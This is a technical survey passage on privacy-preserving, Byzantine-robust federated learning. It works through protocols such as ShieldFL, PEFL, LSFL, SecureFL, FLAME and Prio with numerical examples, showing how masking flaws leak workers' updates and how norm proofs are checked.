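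They add a random number δ to each masked value, so that the servers see r·s + δ for a true value s. To preserve the order of the values, δ has to stay below r·ε/2, where ε is the smallest gap between true values whose order must be kept. This bound limits the protection against a colluding worker who knows s, because dividing the masked value by s gives r with a relative error of at most ε/(2s). If s is a thousand times ε, the estimate is within 0.05% of r, and dividing the other masked values by it gives their true values nearly exactly.

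## ShieldFL and its break: how masked comparisons exposed the updates

The protocol of He, Karimireddy and Jaggi openly gives S2 the distances between updates. ShieldFL (Ma and colleagues, 2022) was designed to reveal nothing to S2. Its workers encrypt their updates instead of splitting them into shares, and S2 only helps S1 compare them. However, *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme With Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) showed that S2 learns the exact difference between any two updates at every coordinate, which reveals far more than the distance between them.

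### Encrypted updates and a split key

Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers. ShieldFL uses the Paillier scheme, in which anyone can turn encryptions of x and y into an encryption of x + y, or multiply an encrypted number by a number they know. Multiplying two encrypted numbers together requires help from the holder of the key.

*Lancelot* (2024) describes ShieldFL's encryption as "two-trapdoor", meaning that the decryption key is split into two parts. A trusted key centre gives one part to S1 and the other to S2. Each server can partially decrypt a ciphertext, but they need both partial decryptions to recover the number. The key centre also splits the same key separately for each worker, giving one part to the worker and the other to S1, so that the workers can decrypt the combined update at the end of a round. Workers upload their encrypted updates only to S1.

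### ShieldFL's rule

Each worker scales its update to length 1 before encrypting it, and the servers check the length. For vectors of length 1, the cosine of the angle between them is simply the sum of the products of their coordinates. The rule then has three steps:

1. S1 finds the update with the lowest cosine to the previous round's aggregate. This update, g\*, becomes the model of what a poisoned update looks like.
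2. S1 computes the cosine between g\* and every update gᵢ, and gives worker i the confidence 1 − cos(gᵢ, g\*).
3. S1 divides the confidences by their sum and uses them as weights for the new aggregate.

Suppose the previous aggregate is (1, 0) and three workers send (0.8, 0.6), (0.96, 0.28) and (−0.6, 0.8). Their cosines to the aggregate are 0.8, 0.96 and −0.6, so the third update, which has the lowest cosine, becomes g\*. The cosines to g\* are 0, −0.352 and 1, and subtracting each from 1 gives confidences of 1, 1.352 and 0. Dividing these by their sum gives weights of about 0.43, 0.57 and 0, and the new aggregate is about (0.89, 0.42).

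Unlike FLTrust, the rule needs no clean dataset. But it always gives some worker a weight of zero, even when every worker is honest, so it may exclude an honest worker with unusual data.

### How the servers compute a cosine

S1 can't multiply encrypted values on its own, so it masks them and has S2 do the multiplication. For each coordinate, S1 draws a random mask r and adds it, under encryption, to the update's value x and the aggregate's value y. It partially decrypts both sums and sends them to S2, which finishes the decryption and sees x + r and y + r. S2 multiplies the two, adds up the products over all coordinates, encrypts the total and returns it.

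S1 then removes the masks. Since (x + r)(y + r) = xy + r(x + y) + r², S1 subtracts r(x + y) and r² under encryption, which it can do because it knows r and holds x and y in encrypted form. S2 supplies its part of the decryption, and S1 obtains the cosine.

S1 draws a new mask for each worker, but it uses the same mask for the worker's update and for the aggregate. The flaw is already visible with a single coordinate:

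| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Update | 3 | 5 |
| Previous aggregate | 2 | 2 |
| Mask | 7 | 11 |
| What S2 decrypts | 10 and 9 | 16 and 13 |
| Difference | 1 | 3 |

The arithmetic is correct. For worker 1, S2 returns 10 · 9 = 90, and S1 subtracts 7 · (3 + 2) + 49 = 84 to get 6, which is 3 · 2. But S2 can also subtract 9 from 10 and learn that worker 1's update exceeds the aggregate by 1. It can also learn that worker 2's update exceeds the aggregate by 3, and therefore that the two updates differ by 2. It can do this for all d coordinates and all workers in every round.

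### From differences to full updates

S2 now needs only one of the vectors to recover them all. If it learns that the previous aggregate was 2, it adds the differences and gets 3 and 5. Every worker decrypts the aggregate to update its model, so any one worker can tell S2 what it was. By contrast, S2 needs d + 1 known updates to recover another one in full from the distances in the protocol of He and colleagues.

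Wu and colleagues also give a method for reconstructing the full gradients from what leaks in the two comparison stages. The length check helps S2 because all accepted updates have length 1 and so lie on a sphere around zero. In the example with three workers and two parameters, S2 knows where the three updates lie relative to one another, and only one circle passes through them. The centre of that circle is zero, so S2 can recover all three updates without outside help.

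With d parameters, this takes d + 1 updates in general position, more than a single round provides for a large model. But S2 can link the rounds. Because the updates have length 1, their differences determine their cosines. S2 can use the cosines to compute the weights and locate the new aggregate relative to the updates. The next round's comparisons then place the next updates relative to that aggregate. With 100 workers, S2 would have enough points after about ten rounds for a model with 1,000 parameters and about 12,000 rounds for one with 1.2 million, although rounding errors could make the result less accurate.

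### Would separate masks have worked?

The obvious fix is to mask the update and the aggregate with different random numbers. Wu and colleagues reject it on the ground that the cosine of two vectors is preserved only if both carry the same mask, but a shared mask doesn't preserve it either, because adding the same vector to two others changes the angle between them. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but adding (1, 1) to both gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose cosine is 0.8. S2 therefore computes the wrong cosine with either kind of masking, and ShieldFL gets the right answer only because S1 corrects the result afterwards.

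S1 can correct for separate masks in the same way. If it masks worker 1's update, 3, with 7 and the aggregate, 2, with 4, S2 sees 10 and 6 and returns 60. S1 subtracts 4 · 3 + 7 · 2 + 7 · 4 = 54, again under encryption, and gets 6. S2 can still compute the difference 10 − 6 = 4, but it is random and tells S2 nothing. Separate masks break the calculation only if S1 keeps the old correction. For products, the fix needs about one extra operation on encrypted data per coordinate and no extra traffic. It doesn't work for some comparisons, such as the median in PEFL, discussed below.

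### The repaired scheme

Wu and colleagues instead replace Paillier with CKKS, a homomorphic scheme for approximate arithmetic on real numbers that lets S1 multiply two encrypted vectors without S2's help. They split the CKKS key the same way as before. S1 multiplies the encrypted update by the encrypted aggregate, adds a fresh random mask to the products, partially decrypts the result and sends it to S2. S2 finishes the decryption, adds up the masked products and returns the total to S1, which subtracts the masks.

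In the example, S1 computes an encryption of 3 · 2 = 6 and might add 20, so S2 sees 26. For worker 2, S1 computes an encryption of 10 and might add 9, so S2 sees 19. S2 learns nothing about the updates from either number, since it never receives a masked update. S1 still learns all the cosines.

The new scheme needs two rounds of interaction per comparison instead of ShieldFL's four. It also shrinks the ciphertexts. At the security level that Wu and colleagues use for comparison, a Paillier ciphertext takes at least 6,144 bits and holds one parameter. With their CKKS settings, a ciphertext consists of two lists of 2,048 numbers with 56 bits each and holds 2,048 parameters. For a model with 1.2 million parameters, the upload per worker works out as follows:

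| What one worker uploads | Size |
|---|---|
| Plain update, 32-bit numbers | 4.8 MB |
| One 64-bit share and a seed | 9.6 MB |
| CKKS ciphertexts | 16.8 MB |
| Paillier ciphertexts | 922 MB |

The CKKS figure may be optimistic because S1 also needs a public evaluation key for its multiplications. That key has a larger modulus, which requires longer lists for the same security. Even so, the encrypted upload is within a small factor of the size of the secret-shared one, and the servers need no precomputed triples.

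In their 2025 experiments, Wu and colleagues report faster training and less communication than with earlier private and robust schemes. They also report that the defence withstands attackers who adapt their updates to the honest ones, including when workers hold different kinds of data. The rule they tested differs from ShieldFL's. It multiplies each worker's confidence by a credit score from past rounds and drops workers whose weight is suspiciously high. It then raises the dropped workers' credit so that the check will catch them again, but if the check misses one in a later round, the extra credit gives that worker more influence. In a simplified analysis of the scheme, they prove that training converges as fast as FedAvg, up to an error that grows with the share of Byzantine workers.

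### What the repair doesn't cover

The security theorem assumes that both servers follow the protocol, although the paper elsewhere says its analysis allows for one malicious server. A dishonest S1 can read any worker's update one coordinate at a time. It encrypts a vector with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere, then asks S2 to help compare it with the update. The "cosine" that comes back is coordinate k of the update. S2 sees only masked numbers, so it can't tell this from a normal comparison. Wu and colleagues leave detecting a server's false computations to future work, perhaps with zero-knowledge proofs.

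Collusion between S1 and one worker is worse, because S1 doesn't have to break the protocol. For each worker, the key centre splits the key that protects everyone's updates, giving one part to S1 and the other to that worker. If any worker hands its part to S1, S1 can decrypt every update it has received. ShieldFL distributes its keys in the same way, and the repair doesn't change this.

The key centre could also decrypt everything. Wu and colleagues suggest that several parties could generate the key jointly, though this would require more communication.

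### The same mistake in PEFL and LSFL

PEFL, published by Liu and colleagues in 2021, had a similar flaw. Schneider, Suresh and Yalame (2024), in *Comments on "Privacy-Enhanced Federated Learning Against Poisoning Adversaries"*, went through its steps and found that S2 can recover every worker's gradient. In PEFL, workers encrypt their updates with S2's public key and send them to S1, so S2 holds the whole key, and masks are the only protection against it. The protocol uses three kinds:

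- To find the coordinate-wise median, S1 adds the same random number to all workers' values at a coordinate. S2 sees how the workers differ from one another.
- To compute each update's correlation with the median, S1 multiplies all coordinates of the update by one random number p.
- To aggregate, S1 adds one random number s to all coordinates of an update.

S2 can recover a worker's update from the masked values it sees in the correlation and aggregation steps. Suppose two coordinates of the update are 3 and 5, the multiplicative mask p is 4, and the additive mask s is 10. S2 sees 12 and 20 in the correlation step, and 13 and 15 in the aggregation step. The second pair differs by 2, so the coordinates also differ by 2. The first pair differs by 8, so p must be 4, and dividing 12 and 20 by 4 gives 3 and 5.

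The shared masks are harder to replace here. S2 can find a median only if the masking preserves the order of the values, and separate random numbers would destroy that order. Schneider and colleagues make the same point about the correlation, which S2 computes directly from the masked vectors. A private version of PEFL would need different methods for computing the median and the correlation.

LSFL, a 2023 design by Zhang and colleagues, avoids encryption. A worker with update w draws Gaussian noise e, then sends w + e to S2 and w − e to S1. S2 sends the sum of its shares to S1, which uses it to compute the average of all updates. For each worker, S1 then halves its own share, subtracts the average and sends the result to S2, which uses it to judge how far that worker's update is from the rest.

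Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues (2025) showed in *DSFL* that one colluding worker can break this. Suppose worker 1 has the update 3 and sends 7 to S2 and −1 to S1, while worker 2 has the update 5 and sends −1 to S2 and 11 to S1. The average is 4, so S1 sends S2 −0.5 − 4 = −4.5 and 5.5 − 4 = 1.5. If worker 1 tells S2 that it sent −1 to S1, S2 can compute 2 · (1.5 + 4.5) − 1 = 11, which is worker 2's other share. Half the sum of worker 2's shares, −1 and 11, is its update, 5. Subtracting one of S1's numbers from the other cancels the average, just as subtraction cancels the mask in ShieldFL.

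These corrections spread slowly. Schneider and colleagues first published their finding about PEFL in January 2023 and reposted it in September 2024 because several later papers had repeated or adopted the flawed constructions. They mention no reply from PEFL's designers. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) proposes an additively masked scheme that uses Paillier encryption only for the defence, and cites privacy equivalent to ShieldFL's as a merit. Compression cuts the scheme's communication by a factor of 17 and its computation by a factor of 25 to 35 compared with the uncompressed version. Because ShieldFL has been broken, equivalence to it is no longer a reason to trust the scheme, though the claim doesn't mean that the scheme has the same flaw.

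### Informal arguments and simulation proofs

The leaks in these designs come from combining several values that share a mask. The designs' reasoning, that a server can't know the true values because it sees only masked ones, misses this because it considers each value alone. A simulation proof has to cover everything a server receives at once. It describes an algorithm, the simulator, that gets only what the server may learn and produces fake messages that nobody can distinguish from the real ones. If such an algorithm exists, the real messages can't reveal more than the server may learn.

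A simulation proof fails for ShieldFL's comparison step. The simulator for S2 would have to produce pairs, such as 10 and 9, whose difference always equals the true difference between an update and the aggregate, without access to either value. If the update and the aggregate had separate masks, the simulator could draw two random numbers.

The protocol that Herath and colleagues propose to replace LSFL also relies on an informal privacy argument. S2 puts the workers into overlapping groups and sends S1 the sum of its shares for each group. S1 adds its own shares and learns each group's total update. Herath and colleagues argue that this is private because there are fewer groups than workers, so the equations for the individual updates have infinitely many solutions. But in their example, one group contains workers 1, 6 and 8, and another contains workers 1, 6 and 9. S1 can subtract one total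 from the other to get the exact difference between the updates of workers 8 and 9. If worker 8 colludes with S1, the two can compute worker 9's update, which is the kind of attack the new design was meant to prevent.

Wu and colleagues prove their repair secure by simulation, but their definition of security gives the simulator all the workers' updates. A simulator with that much information could imitate any protocol, including the original ShieldFL, so meeting the definition doesn't show that the updates stay private. The steps of the proof are stricter than the definition because they replace the updates with random values, and this supports the claim that S2 learns nothing. But the proof doesn't cover an attack in which a worker gives S1 its part of the key.

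## SecureFL and related systems: running the whole robust rule on hidden updates

The protocol of He and colleagues reveals every distance between updates to S2, and the repaired version of ShieldFL still reveals every cosine to S1. The servers can avoid both leaks by computing the entire robust rule on shares and revealing only the combined update. The overhead depends mostly on how many products and comparisons the rule contains.

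### Why some rules cost far more than others

A multiplication on shares takes one exchange of masked numbers, but a comparison takes several. Suppose the servers hold 41 and 28 as shares of 5 modulo 64, where 32 to 63 stand for negative numbers, and want to check the hidden number's sign. Before reduction modulo 64, the sum of two shares lies between 0 and 126. The hidden number is negative if this sum is between 32 and 63, or at least 96, so the servers must check whether it exceeds 31, 63 and 95. Here the sum is 69, which exceeds 31 and 63 but not 95, so the number isn't negative. For −3, with shares 50 and 11, the sum is 61, which exceeds only 31, so the number is negative.

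Each of these questions compares a number known to S1 with one known to S2. For example, the sum exceeds 63 if S2's 28 is greater than 63 − 41 = 22. This is Yao's millionaires' problem, in which two people find out who is richer without revealing their wealth. A common solution cuts both numbers into short blocks of bits, compares the blocks using oblivious transfer, and merges the results. A 64-bit number has sixteen 4-bit blocks, so merging them in pairs takes four more rounds.

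Sorting multiplies this overhead. An ordinary sorting algorithm uses the result of one comparison to choose the next, but the servers must not see the results, so they have to use a sorting network, a fixed list of steps that sorts any input. Each step compares two hidden numbers and swaps them if they are out of order. Batcher's network for 128 numbers has 1,471 steps in 28 stages, which have to run one after another.

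Krum sorts n − 1 distances for each worker and then finds the lowest score, so the number of comparisons doesn't depend on model size. The coordinate-wise median sorts n values at each of the d positions. The table gives the number of comparisons for a model with 1.2 million parameters, with the number of inputs to each sorting network rounded up to the next power of two. SecureFL, the FLTrust variant described below, needs three comparisons per worker.

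| Workers | Krum | Coordinate-wise median | SecureFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 639 | 76 million | 30 |
| 100 | 147,000 | 1.8 billion | 300 |
| 1,000 | 24 million | 29 billion | 3,000 |

Division and square roots are slow because they take many multiplications in sequence. The servers can approximate 1/√x by repeatedly replacing a guess y with y(3 − xy²)/2, and each replacement takes three multiplications in a row. For x = 0.25 and a first guess of 1.5, the next values are 1.83 and 1.98, approaching the correct answer, 2. The first guess has to be roughly the right size, and finding one takes further comparisons. Computing on encrypted data has a similar problem. *AegisFL* (Chen, Qu and Xu, 2024) points out that even max(0, x) needs an iterative approximation under CKKS, with many multiplications in sequence.

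### How SecureFL changes FLTrust

FLTrust compares each update only with the server's reference update, so the number of comparisons grows with n instead of n². But it also rescales every update, replaces negative cosines with zero, and divides by the sum of the trust scores. *Efficient, Private and Robust Federated Learning* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents SecureFL, which keeps FLTrust's logic but moves the slow steps out of the secure computation. S1 holds the root dataset and computes the reference update g₀, scaled to length 1.

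1. **Rescaling.** Each worker scales its own update to length 1 before sharing it. The servers check on shares that the squared length is within a small tolerance ε of 1, which takes d products and two comparisons.
2. **Cosines.** The servers compute the inner product of each hidden update with g₀, doing most of the work before the updates arrive.
3. **Trust scores.** The servers replace a negative cosine with zero, which takes one comparison, and multiply the result by the outcome of the length check. An update that fails the check gets a score of zero.
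4. **Weighted sum.** The servers multiply each update by its hidden trust score and add up the results. S1 opens this sum and the total of the trust scores, and does the division on ordinary numbers.

The second step works because S2 derives its share of each update from a random seed agreed with the worker in advance, so it knows the share before the worker finishes training. Suppose a worker's update is (5, −3), S1 will receive the share (41, 50), and S2's share is (28, 11), all modulo 64. The reference is (2, 1), so the inner product should be 10 − 3 = 7. S1 sends S2 an encryption of (2, 1). Under encryption, S2 computes 28 · 2 + 11 · 1 = 67, which is 3 modulo 64, subtracts a random number, say 10, and returns the encrypted result, −7 or 57. When the worker's share arrives, S1 computes 41 · 2 + 50 · 1 = 132, which is 4, and adds 57 to get 61. S1's 61 and S2's 10 are now shares of 7, and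 the servers have exchanged no messages since the update arrived.

The fourth step saves traffic by reusing the mask from the length check. The servers already opened the masked update for that check, so they don't need to send it again. Reusing the mask is safe because, unlike in ShieldFL, it always covers the same update.

SecureFL could also save one of its three comparisons by dropping the lower limit on an update's length, because an update that is too short only reduces its own influence. *RFLPA* (Mai, Yan and Pang, 2024), which uses one server, checks only the upper limit. Unlike SecureFL, it reveals every worker's trust score to the server.

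### Time and traffic

Hao and colleagues ran both servers on one 2.1 GHz machine with a simulated local network. For a model with 10,000 parameters and no dropouts, they measured:

| Step | Time, 100 workers | Traffic, 100 workers | Time, 300 workers | Traffic, 300 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length check | 9.7 s | 15.7 MB | 31.5 s | 47.0 MB |
| Cosines, before updates arrive | 6.8 s | 0.5 MB | 16.2 s | 0.5 MB |
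| Cosines, after updates arrive | 0.01 s | 0 | 0.01 s | 0 |
| Trust scores | 0.09 s | 66 kB | 0.10 s | 109 kB |
| Weighted sum | 0.07 s | 0.8 kB | 0.23 s | 2.3 kB |
| Whole round | 16.7 s | 16.3 MB | 48.2 s | 47.6 MB |

Nearly all the traffic comes from the products in the length check. The total is 16 bytes per parameter per worker, which matches two 32-bit numbers sent by each server. The comparisons account for less than 1%. A 1 Gbps link carries 16 MB in 0.13 seconds, so computation takes most of the time.

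Time and traffic grow linearly with model size. For 1.2 million parameters and 100 workers, this implies about 2 GB of traffic and 33 minutes per round on the same machine, although a server with many cores would be faster. Each worker uploads one full-length share to S1 and nothing to S2, so it uploads as much as in unprotected training if both use the same number of bits per number.

The measurements leave out the Beaver triples, which Hao and colleagues treat as a one-time overhead. But they also say that the servers can't reuse masks across iterations, so the servers need new triples every round, and the true overhead per round is higher than the table shows.

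With 100 workers and three model architectures, SecureFL ran 2 to 97 times faster and used 2.5 to 129 times less traffic than private versions of Krum, FLTrust and a rule based on cosines between workers. The comparison with FLTrust may overstate SecureFL's advantage. Hao and colleagues count d reciprocal square roots for rescaling one update, but one is enough because all its coordinates are divided by the same length.

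The table also allows a rough estimate of the traffic for the other rules. Adding 200 workers increases the trust-score traffic by 43 kB, or about 0.2 kB per worker, for a comparison and two small multiplications. A step in a sorting network needs about the same operations. For 100 workers, Krum's comparisons would then take about 30 MB, while each server sends 0.96 GB to compute the distances with the matrix method. Hiding the distances would therefore add little traffic to Krum, although the many communication rounds would add delay. The median would take nearly 400 GB per training round.

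### What SecureFL reveals and what it misses

Neither server sees a worker's cosine, trust score or length-check result. S1 learns slightly more than the new model, because it opens the total of the trust scores to avoid a secure division. It can also compute the sum of the squared trust scores by taking the inner product of the weighted sum with g₀. If two workers have scores of 0.8 and 0.6, S1 obtains 1.4 and 1.0, and only those two scores fit. With 100 workers, it learns only the average and spread of the scores.

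A dishonest S1 could learn much more. Workers send nothing to S2 during a round, so S2 relies on S1 to tell it who has dropped out. S1 could claim that 99 of 100 workers had dropped out and open the remaining worker's trust score and weighted update. Dividing the weighted update by the score gives that worker's update, unless the score is zero. Hao and colleagues rule this out by assuming that both servers follow the protocol.

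The length check is also vulnerable to wraparound, as is any norm bound without a limit on each coordinate. SecureFL computes modulo a prime p, and every number modulo a prime is a sum of two squares, so a hostile worker can choose all but two coordinates freely and set the remaining two to pass the check. The update still needs a positive cosine, but the cosine can wrap around too, and about half of all values modulo p count as positive. Checking a limit on each coordinate would take at least one comparison per coordinate, or 120 million for 100 workers and 1.2 million parameters.

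The robustness tests in 2021 didn't cover this attack. They used 100 workers, 20% of them hostile, on activity recognition, handwritten digits and small colour images. Under an attack designed for Krum, SecureFL's error on the colour images was 0.19, against 0.18 for FLTrust and 0.90 for Krum. On the digits, SecureFL's error stayed below 0.1 with up to 80% of workers hostile. These results show that the changes preserve FLTrust's resistance to those attacks, but the tests didn't measure how SecureFL would fare against an attacker who targets its own rule.

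SecureFL also inherits the need for a clean root dataset. *SLVR* (2025) may avoid this need, since its secure computation can use several workers' private data to check an update.

### Rules that change to fit the cryptography

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) defends against backdoors, which make a model give wrong answers on inputs the attacker chooses but behave normally otherwise. It first groups the workers' models by cosine similarity and removes those that point in unusual directions. It then shortens large changes to the median length and adds noise to the combined model to remove what is left of the backdoor. The rule assumes that fewer than half of the workers are hostile.

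Nearly every part of this is slow on shares, because the grouping needs a cosine for every pair of workers, the median needs sorting, and shortening a change needs a square root and a division. FLAME's two-server version uses ABY, a library for two-party computation, and has a measured overhead of up to three orders of magnitude. It also replaces the grouping algorithm HDBSCAN with the simpler DBSCAN, which needs a maximum distance between neighbours fixed in advance instead of adapting it to each group. Test results for FLAME with HDBSCAN may not apply to the private version.

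AegisFL, which uses two servers and a trusted key centre, makes a riskier change to FLAME. If w₀ is the current model, w a worker's model, e the distance between them and S the allowed distance, FLAME uses w₀ + (w − w₀) · min(1, S/e). Chen and colleagues use w · min(1, S/e), because the original formula would add a multiplication under encryption in every round. They argue that this still limits the length. But if w₀ = 10, w = 14 and S = 2, the original formula gives 12 and the new one gives 7, which lowers the parameter even though the worker raised it. They nevertheless report strong robustness in their experiments, so the effect may be smaller in the settings they tested.

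*An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications* (2025) reports that FLTrust was rated the robust rule best suited to secure computation in the work on SAFEFL, a framework for combining the two. In the 2025 paper's own test, 50 rounds took 14.0 hours with FLTrust and 4.0 hours with plain averaging, and FLTrust needed 14 times as many communications. These figures are for replicated2k, the fastest protocol tested, which runs on three servers and assumes that no two of them collude. The two-server protocol semi2k was slower.

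Systems still commonly move awkward steps out of the secure computation. For example, the three-server system in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data* (2026) has the workers do a normalisation that needs minima and maxima, although the system doesn't defend against Byzantine workers.

### A third server for Krum

In an appendix to the 2020 paper, He and colleagues describe a version of Multi-Krum that hides the distances with the help of a third server, S3. Its role, called the crypto provider, comes from SecureNN, an earlier system for training neural networks on secret-shared data. S3 supplies the Beaver triples and helps S1 and S2 compare hidden numbers, but it receives no shares of the updates.

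S1 and S2 compare a hidden number x with a known number r using shares of each bit of x. For each position, they compute shares of the bit of r minus the bit of x, plus 1, plus the number of higher positions where x and r differ. One of the results is zero exactly when x is greater than r. For x = 5 and r = 3, or 101 and 011 in binary, the results from the top bit down are 0, 3 and 3, so x is greater. For x = 3 and r = 5, they are 2, 1 and 3, so x is not greater.

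S1 and S2 multiply the results by random non-zero numbers, shuffle them and send their shares to S3, which checks whether any result is zero. S1 and S2 reverse the comparison half of the time, according to a random bit that only they know, so that S3 doesn't learn the answer. S3 puts the distances in a random order that only it knows, so that S1 and S2 don't learn which workers they are comparing.

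He and colleagues state that no server learns more than the result of Multi-Krum. In their pseudocode, however, S3 prepares the final list of selected workers, so it must know which workers the rule chose. S3 could combine this list with the published model to learn the average update of a known group.

With the third server, workers must also trust that no two of the three servers collude, where before they had to trust only one pair. S3 has every mask a, and S1 and S2 both receive every masked value x − a, so S3 and either of the others could combine them to recover the updates.

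In return, S3 removes most of the precomputation traffic, which is about 9 TB per round for 100 workers with oblivious transfer. With the matrix method, S3 could send S1 and S2 short seeds for their shares of the mask matrix A, compute AAᵀ itself, and send a correction of 100 × 100 numbers, or 80 kB. This combination follows from the design of He and colleagues, though they don't propose it.

### Comparing compressed updates

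Robust rules often need only the distances and angles between updates, which much shorter vectors can approximately preserve. *Enhancing Security and Privacy in Federated Learning using Update Digests* (2024) has the servers compare short digests of the updates, and reports that this reduces the overhead of secure computation by three orders of magnitude.

*Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) combines FLTrust with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss transformation, which multiplies each update by a random matrix with k rows and d columns. If k ≥ (4 + 2 ln(1/δ))/ε², the squared distance between two vectors stays within a factor of 1 ± ε of its original value with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, k = 1,322 is enough for a model of any size.

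The scheme uses two servers and withstood up to 40% Byzantine workers in experiments, even with updates compressed by a factor of 10,000. At that ratio, an update to a model with 1.2 million parameters is compressed to k = 120 entries, and the formula guarantees squared distances only to within about 33%. The estimated cosine of two unrelated updates has a standard deviation of about 0.09. This error matters little if honest updates have a cosine of 0.5 with the reference, but it could matter if workers hold very different data and their true cosines are close to zero.

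The guarantee also assumes that nobody chooses an update to suit the matrix. Suppose the matrix compresses two coordinates into their sum. An honest update (1, 1) and a hostile one (101, −99) both become 2, so the defence can't tell them apart. A real matrix also leaves attackers much freedom, because it maps 1.2 million coordinates to 120. In the 2025 scheme, one server draws the matrix once, at the start of training, so robustness depends on keeping it secret from hostile workers throughout training. Drawing a new matrix after the updates arrive would be safer, but the scheme does much of its encryption work in advance, which would be harder if the matrix kept changing.

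Compression saves less communication when the aggregation weights are hidden from the servers. In the 2025 scheme, the server that runs the defence learns each update's length and cosine and sends the resulting weights to the other server, so both can multiply their shares by known weights without using triples. SecureFL hides the weights, so its servers would still have to open a masked version of every uncompressed update to compute the weighted sum. A compressed length check would only halve SecureFL's traffic, from 16 to about 8 bytes per parameter and worker.

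## Prio and PINE: proving that a hidden update is not too long

SecureFL's servers check every update against a reference, which requires them to multiply and compare hidden numbers. A norm bound applies to each update separately, and the worker knows whether its own update complies. The worker can therefore do most of the computation and send the servers a proof that the update is short enough. The servers check the proof without seeing the update, discard updates whose proof fails, and add up their shares of the rest.

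Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017) designed such proofs in *Prio* for collecting statistics from phones and cars. Rothblum, Omri and colleagues (2023) made them efficient enough in *PINE* for the long vectors used in model training. The approach suits any rule that checks each update separately against public criteria. It can't replace Krum or the median, which compare updates from different workers, because a worker can't prove anything about updates it hasn't seen. It also can't stop plausible lies. Prio's servers can reject a car's report that it is travelling at 100,000 km/h, but not a report of 120 km/h from a car that is standing still.

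### Turning the check into a polynomial

Suppose that a worker's update is (2, 3), the norm bound is 4, and all arithmetic is modulo the prime 101. The servers hold shares of 2 and 3 and want to know that the squared length, 13, is at most 16. With Beaver triples, they would have to communicate for each of the two squarings. In Prio, the worker does the squarings and packs the results into one polynomial:

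1. The worker numbers the multiplications in the check. Here, multiplication 1 is 2 · 2 and multiplication 2 is 3 · 3.
2. It finds a polynomial f that passes through the left-hand factors, so that f(1) = 2 and f(2) = 3, and a polynomial g that passes through the right-hand factors. It also picks random values for f(0) and g(0). If these are 5 and 7, then f(t) = 5 − 5t + 2t² and g(t) = 7 − 8t + 3t².
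3. It multiplies the two polynomials to get h(t) = 35 − 75t + 69t² − 31t³ + 6t⁴. The value of h at each position is the result of that multiplication, so h(1) = 4 and h(2) = 9.
4. It splits f(0), g(0) and the five coefficients of h into shares and sends them to the servers along with the shares of the update.

Each server can now compute its share of the squared length, h(1) + h(2) = 13, without communicating, because evaluating a polynomial at a known position takes only additions and multiplications by public numbers. But the servers don't yet know that h is the product of f and g, and if it isn't, the sum may not be the squared length.

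They test this at a random position r, which they choose after the worker has sent everything. Suppose r = 10. Three points determine f, and f(10) is a weighted sum of them with public weights: 36 · f(0) − 80 · f(1) + 45 · f(2). Each server applies the weights to its own shares:

| | Hidden value | S1's share | S2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(0) | 5 | 60 | 46 |
| f(1), the first coordinate | 2 | 33 | 70 |
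| f(2), the second coordinate | 3 | 90 | 14 |
| f(10) | 54 | 35 | 19 |

In the same way, the servers get shares of g(10) = 25 and h(10) = 37. They then do one multiplication on shares to check that 54 · 25 = 1350, which is 37 modulo 101. The servers do only this one multiplication, however many the check contains.

The servers also have to check that 13 is at most 16. The worker sends shares of the binary digits of 13 and of 16 − 13 = 3. The servers check that the two numbers add up to 16, that the first matches the squared length, and that every digit b is 0 or 1, meaning that b(b − 1) = 0. The worker includes these multiplications in the same proof. If the squared length were 20, the second number would have to be −4, which is 97 modulo 101, and five binary digits can only represent numbers up to 31.

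### Why a false proof rarely passes

Suppose a hostile worker holds (2, 30). The squares are 4 and 900, and 900 is 92 modulo 101. The worker wants the servers to believe that the squares sum to 13, so it sends a polynomial h with h(1) = 4 and h(2) = 9. But f(2) · g(2) = 92, so f · g − h isn't the zero polynomial.

A polynomial of degree k that isn't zero everywhere has at most k zeros modulo a prime. In this example, f · g − h has degree at most 4, so if it isn't zero everywhere, it has at most four zeros among the 101 possible positions. The worker has to fix h before it knows r, so it can't choose h to make r one of those zeros.

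A dishonest worker could also exploit the Beaver triple that the servers need for their single multiplication, because in Prio the worker supplies it. A wrong triple, with c = ab + α, shifts the product by α. If the worker also sent h = f · g + α, the two errors would cancel at every r. The servers therefore test r · (f(r) · g(r) − h(r)) instead. This multiplies the error in h by r but not the error in the triple, so the two cancel only if r = 1. The extra factor raises the degree of the tested polynomial by one, so a check with M multiplications accepts a false proof for at most 2M + 1 values of r. With a 64-bit modulus and 1.2 million squarings, the probability of accepting a false proof is about 1.3 · 10⁻¹³.

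This bound holds however much computing power the worker has, but only if both servers are honest. A dishonest server could accept a bad update or add any number to its share of the total.

### Why the servers learn one bit

When the worker is honest, everything S1 receives is either random or predictable. Its shares of the update, f(0), g(0) and h are uniformly random. In the Beaver multiplication, it sees f(r) and g(r) only masked by the random values a and b. At the end, the servers exchange shares of the test result. This result is zero, so S1 can predict S2's share from its own. A simulator could produce all these messages without knowing the update, so S1 learns only whether the update passed. The same argument applies to S2.

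The random values f(0) and g(0) protect the update from a server that cheats. If S2 altered its share of a coordinate, the test result would no longer be zero and would depend on f(r) and g(r). But f(0) and g(0) make f(r) and g(r) random, so they reveal nothing about the update unless r is the position of one of the multiplications.

In their 2017 tests, Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh ran five servers around the world that summed private vectors. Prio was 5.7 times slower than collecting the data with no privacy, whereas a version with conventional zero-knowledge proofs was 267 times slower. For a survey with 434 true-or-false questions, a client needed 26 ms of computation and the servers less than 2 ms per submission on average. The servers exchanged a few hundred bytes to check each submission.

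### A shorter proof for long updates

A model update is much larger than a survey with 434 answers. In Prio, h has about two coefficients for every multiplication, so squaring each parameter in an update with 1.2 million parameters adds about 2.4 million numbers. At 64 bits each, the squarings alone add 19 MB to an upload of 9.6 MB.

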